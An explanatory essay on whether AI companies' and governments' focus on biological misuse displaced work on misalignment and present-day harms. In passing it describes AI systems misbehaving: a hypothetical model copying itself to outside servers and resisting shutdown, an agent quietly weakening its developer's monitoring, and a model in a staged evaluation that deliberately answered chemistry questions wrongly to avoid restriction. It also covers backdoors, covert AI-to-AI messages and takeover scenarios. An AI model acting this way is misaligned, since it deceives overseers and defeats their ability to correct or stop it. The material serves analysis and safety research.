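# Did the focus on AI-enabled biological weapons displace research on misalignment and present-day harms?

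## How biological misuse came to lead the AI risk agenda

Biological misuse of AI means deliberately using an AI system to help make or release a harmful biological agent. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models and several governments have made this risk a leading focus of their safety tests and policies. They often handle it within the wider category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Critics from quite different camps suspect that this focus drew effort away from work on other risks, mainly misalignment (and the loss of control it could bring) and the harms that AI systems already cause.

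### Three concerns, and who works on them

Biological misuse is probably the easiest AI risk to picture. Someone with a grudge and no laboratory training asks a chatbot which pathogen to grow and how to get hold of it, then comes back with more questions when the culture dies. Specialists want to know the uplift, meaning how much the AI system improves that person's chance of success compared with the tools they already had, such as a search engine. Most of them come from biosecurity. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a survey of the field from early 2026, draws on interviews with researchers at SecureBio (a non-profit that tests AI models on virology), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

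Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. It may lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. For example, a model might copy itself from its developer's computers to rented servers, earn the money to pay for them, and keep running after staff try to shut it down. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Alignment researchers work on the problem at AI companies, universities and small non-profits. One such group, ARC Evals (later METR), specialised in testing whether models could replicate on their own.

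Present-day harms are those that researchers and journalists have already documented from AI systems in use, including discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and errors in military targeting. For example, police might arrest a man because face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a stranger's. The people who study these harms are loosely called AI ethics scholars. They include computer scientists who measure bias, as well as lawyers and sociologists, and they often work with civil-society groups.

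Writers often classify AI-enabled biological weapons and misalignment as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The label can mislead for biological weapons, since an attack could kill thousands of people and still fall far short of either outcome.

### Two meanings of misuse

The word "misuse" also hides a distinction. Shlegeris (2019), in *Two different meanings of “misuse”*, a short comment on the forum LessWrong, split it according to who does the misusing. (The date comes from a bibliography and looks too early, since the comment links to a proposal about "frontier AI development", which is the vocabulary of later years.)

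In Shlegeris's first sense, weak actors gain abilities that greatly increase the harm they can do. He considered this a huge problem only where the same technology does not strengthen defenders to a similar degree, which is why he wrote of "offense-dominant" capabilities. His standard example is terrorists who use AI to design bioweapons beyond their present skill. He compared them with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried seriously to produce biological weapons and failed. In his second sense, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everybody else. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup from within and then keep the whole population under surveillance, or the chief executive of an AI company might do the same with the company's own system.

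Against weak actors, a company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. These measures do little against a chief executive or a government with full authority over the model, so for those cases Shlegeris looked to transparency, computer security and protection against insiders. He worried that people who confuse the two senses of misuse will overinvest in the technical fixes for the first. One reader replied that refusals might also help with the second, because an executive planning a takeover would need a version of the model without them, and a company can control who gets one. Another pointed out that the proposed measures do not restrain whoever is officially in charge.

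Others have made a similar distinction. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, uses bioweapons to show how radically the governance problem changes depending on who the actor is. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) separates concentration-of-power scenarios from catastrophic misuse, and notes that many company policies cover catastrophic misuse, usually cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

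The measures that companies and governments have built since 2023 mostly address weak actors. The terms "novice" and "non-state actor" recur throughout their documents. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI assistance, than about novices. But a lone postdoc is still weak in Shlegeris's sense, because they control neither a state nor a company.

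### From GPT-4 to the first policies, 2023

Biological misuse was one of many risks OpenAI considered when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company published the model with a system card, a report describing a model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI had been recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 since August 2022, and the card covered twelve areas of risk. Hallucination came first and weapons came fifth, after bias and disinformation. The three pages on weapons covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons together.

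The testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours. It could also identify mutations that alter how harmful a pathogen is. But the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. The same card also reported a preliminary test for loss of control, which found that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate autonomously.

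For *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin (2023) spoke to some of the people involved. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had spent about ten hours with the model, said, "I didn’t think it was that scary." But her questions had concerned disinformation, hacking and military systems, so her impression is weak evidence about biology. Yong-Bee Lim, a specialist at the Council on Strategic Risks who commented on the published card, noted that the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps from acquiring material to developing a pathogen and distributing it. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher on AI evaluation, was struck by the novelty of the exercise, as he could not recall a developer writing about a concrete system in this way before.

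A student exercise then drew more attention to the topic than the card had. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) recount in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, a few weeks later, *Science* reported on undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had asked chatbots for help in obtaining a pandemic virus. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and described how someone could make them from synthetic DNA. Many more reports followed and helped bring the subject to policymakers at the highest levels. However, the exercise could not show uplift because, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, it had no comparison group working from the internet alone.

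In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, when it will act and what safeguards it will then apply. The company is supposed to apply stated safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic arranged its thresholds in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of replicating on its own. Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever it could not provide the safeguards that its models' abilities required.

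Within misuse, Anthropic named bioweapons as its "first area of effort" for evaluation, with cyberattacks and the rest of CBRN to follow. That phrase reasonably reflects biology's new rank among kinds of misuse, but it does not show that Anthropic had set loss of control aside. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave two examples, terrorists or states making bioweapons and models acting against their designers' intent. The autonomy threshold was set at a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks, while outside experts were still helping to develop the biological evaluations.

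The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered only catastrophes directly caused by a model, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic described its work on present-day harms such as bias and misinformation as complementary, and the policy set no thresholds for that work. Anthropic has since replaced this version several times, most recently with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

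Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed at the end of October 2023, required companies to report to the government on their largest models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition, this applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Unlike Anthropic's thresholds, these measure the size of a training run, which a company can calculate in advance and which is a rough proxy for what the finished model can do. A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed specialised biological models, which typically need far less computing power than chatbots.

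Companies above the threshold also had to hand over the results of their red-team tests, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order's interim list of subjects for these tests began with biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, followed by software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and, finally, self-replication. A separate section covered CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

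President Trump later rescinded the order. According to Transformer, he also ordered that Biden's DNA rules be replaced with broader ones, but the deadline passed without a replacement, and by early 2026 no screening requirement applied to anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy since the Biden order, away from AI safety in the sense of encoding human values and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

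Britain took up the issue at about the same time as the United States. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned before his AI summit in November 2023 that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and the leaders who attended repeated the concern in their declaration, as Lentzos and colleagues relate. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began testing AI models for biological risks, and so did its American counterpart.

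### Doubts, and the safeguards of 2025

Better-controlled studies came only after these policies, and Peppin and colleagues reviewed them in December 2024. In one, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, randomly assigned 45 people to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 people, half biology PhDs and half undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. The reviewers concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk and that the evidence did not support the popular alarm. Both experiments tested only information and planning, not laboratory work, and neither was large enough to rule out a modest effect.

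Lentzos and colleagues welcomed the money and attention but warned the disarmament community that "an overly narrow threat focus" could obscure other risks.

Findings about 2024 models soon became outdated. Transformer reports that in spring 2025 SecureBio published a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But a written test is quite different from laboratory work. In a trial that the non-profit Active Site published in early 2026, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, and a mid-2025 model gave them no significant advantage over the internet.

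In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had deployed under its ASL-3 standard, and described the measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It acknowledged in a shorter notice, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the higher standard unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Some of the new measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The rest dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Classifiers, smaller programs that monitor conversations in real time, were meant to block a narrow class of weapons-related content, and Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a way past them.

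OpenAI followed within weeks. In June it announced new biological safeguards in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), and in July it launched ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as the first product it had rated "High" for biological risk. The threshold for High was meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached this threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution, but Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) took the rating to mean that the model can give novices such help. Anthropic's basis for its ASL-3 protections changed within a year. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it based them on capabilities the model had demonstrated, according to Transformer.

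### Three objections

Some alignment researchers object that companies and governments have concentrated on dangerous users and done little about the danger of losing control of AI systems. AI ethics scholars object that talk of future catastrophe, including engineered pandemics, has drawn attention away from the harms that deployed systems already do to people. Critics from several camps say biological misuse is a convenient risk for AI companies to put first, because they can measure it and guard against it while they continue to build AI systems.

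## What it would take for one risk to displace another

The claim that the focus on biology displaced other work means that people would have done more about misalignment or present-day harms if companies and governments had not put biological misuse first. This compares what happened with an alternative that nobody has observed. Economists call this kind of displacement crowding out. The opposite effect is complementarity, in which work on biology leads to more or better work on the other risk.

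The biological focus displaced alignment work if people would have done more alignment work without it. How much they would have done has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on what "without the biological focus" means. Officials might have worried about AI just as much and turned to loss of control instead. Or bioweapons may be what caught their attention, and without them officials would have done less about AI risks of any kind. The displacement objection requires something like the first scenario to be true.

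### Shares, priorities and conflicts

The easiest mistake is to treat a topic's small share of the field as evidence that it was displaced. The table uses invented figures for a field that starts with 50 alignment researchers, 50 ethics researchers and nobody working on biology. It gives three ways in which 30 people might come to work on biological misuse.

| | Alignment | AI ethics | Biosecurity | Total |
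|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 0 | 100 |
| (a) Thirty biosecurity experts join | 50 (38%) | 50 (38%) | 30 (23%) | 130 |
| (b) Thirty existing researchers switch | 35 (35%) | 35 (35%) | 30 (30%) | 100 |
| (c) Thirty join, and the publicity brings ten more alignment researchers | 60 (43%) | 50 (36%) | 30 (21%) | 140 |

Shares of the field alone cannot show whether displacement happened. In case (a), each older group falls from 50% of the field to 38%, but everyone in it carries on as before. In case (b), 15 people leave each group and their old projects stop. In case (c), alignment's share falls to 43% even though the number of people working on it rises to 60. Ethics has almost the same share in cases (b) and (c), at 35% and 36%, but it loses 15 people in case (b) and nobody in case (c).

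Counting people is better, but a count over time only compares the field with its own past. Measuring displacement requires comparing the field with what it would have been otherwise. Suppose ten students were about to go into AI ethics but chose biosecurity because that was where the jobs were. Ethics would still have its 50 researchers, so a before-and-after count would show no change, even though the field would have ten fewer people than if those students had joined.

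Arguing that a risk deserves higher priority is also different from claiming that another risk displaced it. Loss of control could deserve ten times the budget of biological misuse even if all the money spent on biology came from donors who would never have funded anything else. Displacement can also be good if the people who switch leave a project that was making no progress.

The word "distraction" tends to blur the claim that a risk is displacing other work with the claim that the risk isn't real. In an online discussion of extinction risk from AI, one commenter asked readers to imagine a campaigner against police corruption who finds the newspapers full of warnings about officers possessed by demons. The campaigner would call this a distraction, but would mostly mean that there are no demons. Likewise, a critic who doubts that chatbots give novices any real uplift may call biological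 testing a distraction when they are really objecting to the evidence. That objection can be correct even if the testing has displaced no other work.

Finally, the remedy for one risk may make another worse. Monitoring every chatbot conversation for signs of weapons work might catch a terrorist but would also extend surveillance. This conflict would exist even with unlimited money and staff, so it is separate from displacement.

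### What can run short

One kind of work can displace another only if the two compete for something scarce. In a 2023 essay for Noema, Blake Richards and his co-authors worried that talk of superintelligent AI could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers. They were writing about extinction, not biological misuse, but their list is useful because these groups are short of different things.

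Official agenda time is probably the hardest resource to expand. Senators who spend an hour debating one bill cannot spend that hour on another, and they cannot add hours the way a research field can train or hire more people.

The supply of skilled staff is nearly as fixed over a year or two, since expertise takes a long time to build. But the different kinds of research only partly rely on the same experts. A virologist who joins an AI company to write questions about pathogens could not have done alignment research without retraining, while an engineer who builds the software for running tests could have worked on either. When a company assigns that engineer to biology, its alignment team may well have less engineering help, even if the company has also hired a dozen virologists from outside.

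An approved budget is fixed, but over several years donors can give more, and a frightening new risk may persuade them to do so.

The amount of public attention available for AI is even less fixed. A front page has limited room, but an editor can fit in another story about AI by dropping one about house prices.

Unlike all of these, the scope of a law is not a quantity. Drafters can add a second risk to a definition with a line of text, but they may lack the political support to pass the longer version. Once a law is in force, its scope stays the same until somebody amends it, so an omission can last for years after the lack of support that caused it has ended.

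### Do worries compete?

Most of the debate over whether one AI concern displaces another is about human extinction and present-day harms, and biological weapons barely come up. The reasoning also applies to biological weapons, though some of the conclusions may not.

In 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu described the damage that existing AI can do, such as causing unemployment and being used by authoritarian states. He concluded that people should recognise these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021) that the conclusion did not follow. Climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, he argued, but it would be absurd to infer from this that nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

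In a follow-up, Alexander considered a kinder reading of Acemoglu, that people have a limited supply of worry and worrying about superintelligence leaves too little for current AI. He tested this by making the same argument about other subjects, for example that people should stop worrying about nuclear war and worry about the civil war in Ethiopia, or forget pandemic preparedness because so many patients are dying of pneumonia now. He thought these arguments sounded strange and that hardly anyone made them, which would be surprising if worries generally competed. For the argument to work for AI, near-term and long-term risk would have to be substitutes, like butter and margarine, and he saw no reason why this pair should be so unusual.

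Elon Musk had given money to research on long-term AI risk. If Musk stopped, Alexander expected him to spend the money on another extravagant project of his own. Alexander saw no reason why Musk would give it to people working on near-term harms.

Many of Alexander's readers replied that they heard such arguments all the time. In early 2020, for example, commentators had told the public to worry about ordinary flu instead of the new coronavirus. This is a fair objection to his claim about how people talk, and in any case, how odd a sentence sounds is weak evidence about how budgets work. The point about Musk is much stronger because it concerns what the donor would otherwise have done.

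In a public debate, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called talk of extinction a distraction from bias and misinformation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote afterward that by that logic everything distracts from everything, so climate change would distract from obesity, and obesity from the attack on the US Capitol. He later added, as a comparison, that stories about police incompetence do not obviously reduce the number of stories about police corruption, and may increase it if they sell newspapers, at the expense of articles about unrelated subjects.

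A reader who doubted this pointed out that many reporters have a fixed beat, so a new technology story is likely to replace another technology story. Byrnes answered that far more reporters covered Ukraine after Russia's February 2022 invasion than before. Both could easily be right over different periods, because a technology desk's staff is fixed in any given month but an editor could double it within a year.

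Byrnes suspected that the people who complain of distraction were competing for status rather than simply confused. Those who warn about extinction and those who study present harms are often rivals, so when journalists and officials treat one side as the authorities on AI, the other side loses standing, and with it some influence on every other question. Standing can therefore be zero-sum even when press coverage is not. It is unclear how far this applies to biological misuse, since most biosecurity specialists belong to neither camp and might take influence from both or from neither.

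The usual reply to Alexander and Byrnes is that resources are finite, so priorities matter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, later wrote in Undark that people can in theory attend to both immediate and long-term concerns, but in practice "money and attention are finite". Raising one therefore means giving up something else of value. Calo noted that the signatories had themselves chosen the word "priority". In an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, Lovely described how this applies to lawmakers. Even if voters can worry about more than one thing, as survey experiments suggest, Congress has limited attention and political capital, and may neglect bias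 while it deals with extinction.

Byrnes accepted part of this. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity, all of it to climate work, has no donations left for heart disease, and someone who spends their career on one problem cannot also spend it on another.

The reply is right that new work takes people or money from something else, but it does not establish from what. If a government department puts ten more people on biological misuse, they might come from the alignment team, the discrimination team, or an unrelated office, such as fisheries. Alignment loses out only if the two subjects draw on the same pool, the people who moved were likely to have worked on alignment otherwise, and the new work does not attract enough extra people or money to make up the difference.

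In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. For each effect that critics blame on such talk, they asked whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would pull effort away from current harms. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, and extra investment could also pay for work on current problems. They concluded that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", but that some distraction could still occur.

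Swoboda and colleagues' method is sound, but their conclusion is hard to apply to biology. They count biological weapons made with AI and misaligned AI as separate routes to existential catastrophe, and weigh the two together against present-day harms. They did not ask whether attention to biological weapons takes effort away from work on misalignment.

### A summit, a grant and a definition

A summit agenda looks like the clearest case for displacement, because the hours are fixed. A morning spent on engineered pandemics can't also be spent on face-recognition errors, though whether one displaced the other depends on what the organisers would otherwise have scheduled. A draft programme showing that they dropped a session on discrimination to make room for biology would be strong evidence. If they dropped a session on cyberattacks instead, biology displaced other work on misuse, not work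 on misalignment or present-day harms. And if fear of bioweapons was a large part of why a government called the summit, there might have been no summit without it.

Swoboda and colleagues defend the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's 2023 summit by comparing it with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. This may be a good argument for that priority, but it doesn't show what ministers would have discussed otherwise.

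The answer nearly reverses when the money is reserved for pandemics. Suppose a foundation sets aside $20 million a year to prevent pandemics, and its staff spend $5 million of it on testing AI models for biological risk (these figures are also invented). If they had ignored AI, they would have spent the $5 million on vaccines or on monitoring for new diseases. The testing therefore displaced other pandemic work and took nothing from alignment research, even if a chart of "AI safety spending" showed far more money going to biological risk. But the restriction lasts only until the trustees next set their budgets. If they then expand the pandemic programme by cutting the AI programme, alignment researchers have a legitimate complaint.

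A legal definition is the hardest of the three to judge. A bill might oblige AI companies to report any "serious risk" from their models, and define this as a risk that a model will help someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. That definition would exclude the risk that a model evades its developer's control or wrongly denies people housing. Whether the focus on biology caused those gaps depends on what legislators would have passed without it. If an earlier draft covered any serious injury or loss of control, and legislators narrowed it because bioweapons were the only danger they could agree on, the narrowing looks like displacement. But if they would have passed nothing without the fear of bioweapons, both gaps would exist without the law too. The law might even make them easier to close, since amending a reporting law is usually easier than passing the first one.

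Drafters can also put biological risks first without leaving out other risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI still covered self-replication, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that it also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. To find out whether biology pushed anything out of the order, one would have to look at its drafting history.

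## The objection from alignment researchers: loss of control is left unaddressed

Alignment researchers who object to the focus on biological weapons mostly accept that the weapons are dangerous. Their complaint is about what companies and governments neglect in the meantime. No single author sets out the whole argument, but the pieces fit together as four premises:

1. Loss of control is a larger danger than biological misuse, or a harder one to prevent.
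2. The usual safeguards against misuse (training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, testing it before public release) do little against a misaligned model.
3. The people, money and political time available for AI risk are limited.
4. Policymakers who hear mainly about weapons conclude that the problem is bad users.

Someone could accept all the claims here about the size of the danger and the weakness of the safeguards and still think that the focus on biology displaced nothing. Loss of control would then be one more underfunded problem. The charge of displacement depends on the claims about limited effort and about policymakers, which have much less support.

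### Which danger is larger, and which comes first

The most extreme case for putting loss of control first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for about two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) starts from the leading companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a person can do. MIRI expects progress to continue to artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything, including science and war. It argues that such a system would pursue its goals tenaciously, because long and difficult projects require that. The chess program Stockfish already does this in a small way, as it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent tries, even though it has no desires in the human sense.

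Getting the right goal into an AI system is difficult. Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who crave sugar. Almost any unintended goal would give a superintelligence a use for more energy and computers, and a reason to stop people from switching it off. MIRI concludes that human extinction is the default outcome. Its research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

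The premise would hold with a lower figure. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, as saying he would tell governments the risk is 10% over 20 years, although in 2024 he also said he thought it was above 50%. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, far more than from a pandemic that was certain to kill 100 million. But someone who finds MIRI's story fanciful and puts the chance at one in a million gets 8,000 expected deaths, and would rank bioterrorism far higher. Most of the disagreement is about whether the story is plausible at all.

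Another reply concerns the order of events rather than the size of the danger. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* holds that deliberate harm will appear much earlier in the development of AI than loss of control. The essay responds to an estimate by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, that if somebody built human-level AI by 2070, there would be a 15% chance of humanity going extinct or losing most of its potential through loss of control. According to the essay, that figure makes sense only if humanity survives long enough to face that risk. If there is a 20% chance that deliberate misuse destroys civilisation first, the overall chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe is 80% of 15%, or 12%. This correction is modest, and it shrinks further if most biological attacks would leave enough survivors for loss of control to remain possible.

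The reply is more persuasive when it accounts for the speed of progress. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* considers the time between AI becoming able to speed up biological research and a superintelligence controlling everything. If that time is long, AI makes biological risk worse well before it can reliably prevent a pandemic capable of causing extinction. If it is short, terrorists have little time to exploit AI, but alignment researchers also have little time to solve their problem. AI therefore adds least to biological risk in the scenarios where an AI takeover is most likely.

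So the choice between the two risks depends partly on how fast people expect AI to improve. MIRI's staff wrote in 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. People who expect decades of gradual improvement have good reason to prioritize biological risks, even if they agree that a hostile superintelligence would be worse.

Alignment researchers can answer that work on a danger that arrives later may still need to start earlier. If someone gets around a weapons filter, the company can fix it. MIRI argues that there may be no chance to fix a superintelligence with the wrong goals, because the first serious failure could kill everyone who might learn from it.

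### What the usual safeguards can catch

Classifiers like Anthropic's can block a user's request for help growing a dangerous pathogen because the topic makes the request recognizable. Suppose instead that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, is writing code for its own developer and quietly weakens the company's monitoring software. A weapons filter would not detect this, because no outsider has made a request and the code looks ordinary.

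Tests may also fail because a capable model might recognise them. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with great power. Giving them power in a board game, while they know someone is watching, would reveal very little. MIRI therefore thinks that no amount of behavioural testing in artificial settings could show that a superintelligence is safe.

Experiments have found some evidence of this kind of behaviour in existing models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an example from research by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research. A model taking a chemistry test saw a note that it would not be deployed if it performed too well, and it reasoned that it should get some answers wrong. CSIS stresses that researchers stage these situations deliberately and that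 the results do not show malice in released models. Still, the example ought to worry biosecurity specialists too, because a model that deliberately underperformed on a biology test would look too weak to help a terrorist.

Testing before release can also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) contrasts AI with cars and children's toys, where the main danger is to the customer and a test before sale makes sense. A powerful model can do harm while still inside the company if somebody steals it, employees secretly misuse it, or it pursues unintended goals during training or internal use. METR wanted companies to test models before using them widely in-house, forecast future models' capabilities, and monitor internal use. It also called for better security and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

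METR mainly objects to when companies test. In its footnotes, it writes that testing before release can prevent many harms, including the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and that companies should not stop doing it. Two of the three dangers it lists also involve people misusing a model, and someone who stole one might well want it for a bioweapon. A company that followed METR's advice would probably improve its defences against biological misuse too. METR calls its preferred policies "much more neglected" than testing before release, but it does not attribute that neglect to the focus on biology.

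Zach Stein-Perlman, who rates AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of preparation. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. He thought OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published reasonable plans for preventing misuse through their own services, with decent evidence that the plans worked. DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. He doubted xAI's claims, partly because its model did not refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent.

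He found the plans for misalignment much thinner. Anthropic promised to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but only once its AI could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. DeepMind's plan was good in outline, but it had too little detail for him to believe in it. OpenAI had not made clear what would trigger its safeguards. xAI planned to measure how often its model lied in certain situations and then train or prompt it to be more honest, which in his view missed the danger of a model that schemes subtly.

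Stein-Perlman considers misuse through a company's own service relatively unimportant and fairly easy to prevent. He thinks misalignment and the theft of models by states are far harder problems, so he took the companies' uneven record on misuse as a bad sign. But he did not claim that work on misuse had held back work on misalignment, and his comparison cannot show that it did. The companies' plans for the two problems would probably have differed in quality even with equal effort, because engineers know how to build a classifier but nobody knows how to guarantee the goals of a superintelligence. The comparison is also dated, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and companies made some release decisions in 2026 on alignment grounds.

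### Ngo's case against the distinction

All of this assumes that misuse and misalignment are separate problems with separate remedies. Richard Ngo disputes that in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. People now use AI systems as tools, but he argues that once the systems act as agents, misusing one will basically mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. From then on, its behaviour will look much the same as if it were acting without orders.

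Concern about AI-enabled biological weapons seems to be shifting toward AI autonomy. Summarizing an interview with a biosecurity researcher, Robert Wiblin describes autonomy as "a key accelerant", because more people can attempt an attack as AI agents complete more of the laboratory workflow without help.

Ngo expects the technical work to overlap as well. Developers worry that a model might behave well for a long time and then switch to a different policy, or that an attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In both cases, they have to find the inputs that cause the change. One AI might also send another a concealed message that leads it to do harm, much as a person jailbreaks a model by wording a prompt so that it ignores its safety training.

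He proposes that researchers think about "misaligned coalitions" instead, meaning groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. A terrorist group with AI agents would qualify, and a law-breaking corporation might too. He thinks that for most purposes it does not matter whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

If Ngo is right, some of the work on preventing misuse already helps with misalignment, and alignment researchers are exaggerating the gap. How much it helps depends on the safeguard. Software that records and reviews everything an agent does could catch harmful behaviour whether the user or the model initiated it. Companies' safeguards for biology have been of a much less adaptable sort, such as classifiers that detect questions about pathogens. Aligning a model with its user can even make misuse easier, because a model that faithfully does whatever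 its user wants would also do what a terrorist wants. Ngo offered his argument as a provocation in a talk of about five minutes, and it is best read as a proposal for research.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* goes further, arguing that if developers can stop an AI from doing harm when a cunning adversary orders it to, they have almost certainly stopped it from doing harm that nobody intended. MIRI's comparison with a tamed tiger suggests why this may be wrong. A trainer can teach a tiger not to attack, but the tiger still does not care whether the trainer lives, and it may attack if it gets hungry enough. Likewise, a model might learn to refuse every harmful request and still have harmful goals of its own.

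### Where the effort went

Alignment researchers have offered little evidence that the focus on AI-enabled biological weapons took effort that would otherwise have gone to alignment. This is hard to show, even though everyone agrees that effort is limited in some sense.

Alignment researchers can point to at least one case in which alignment work was short of resources. MIRI recounts that OpenAI announced a team in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligent AI and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had severely under-resourced it. Biological testing was expanding at the time, but MIRI draws no connection between the two developments. An AI company's products also compete with alignment research for staff and computers, much more than a biosecurity team does.

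MIRI also does not expect even a well-funded crash programme in alignment research to succeed, because too few experts could tell a working solution from a fatal one. On that view, moving every biosecurity specialist at OpenAI into alignment research would achieve very little. The scarce resource that matters most to MIRI is politicians' attention, because it wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to align it. As a first step, governments would build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, keeping advanced AI work in a few monitored locations, and agreeing in advance on who can order a shutdown.

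Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, takes the opposite view and thinks that loss of control gets too much attention. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that some technology may let a small group devastate humanity cheaply and easily. Candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nielsen argues that superintelligent AI would make such things far easier to discover and build, and that it would then matter little whether a person or a runaway machine used them.

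Nielsen believes the emphasis on rogue AI does harm in two ways. Many people find runaway machines implausible, so they dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. Others take the scenario seriously and go into alignment research, which makes AI systems easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. In the mid-2010s, for example, Paul Christiano began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. It is now a standard alignment method and was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT. Companies will pay for this kind of safety work because it improves their products. They have much less reason to pay for preventing the spread of dangerous technologies, so Nielsen expects too little of that work to happen.

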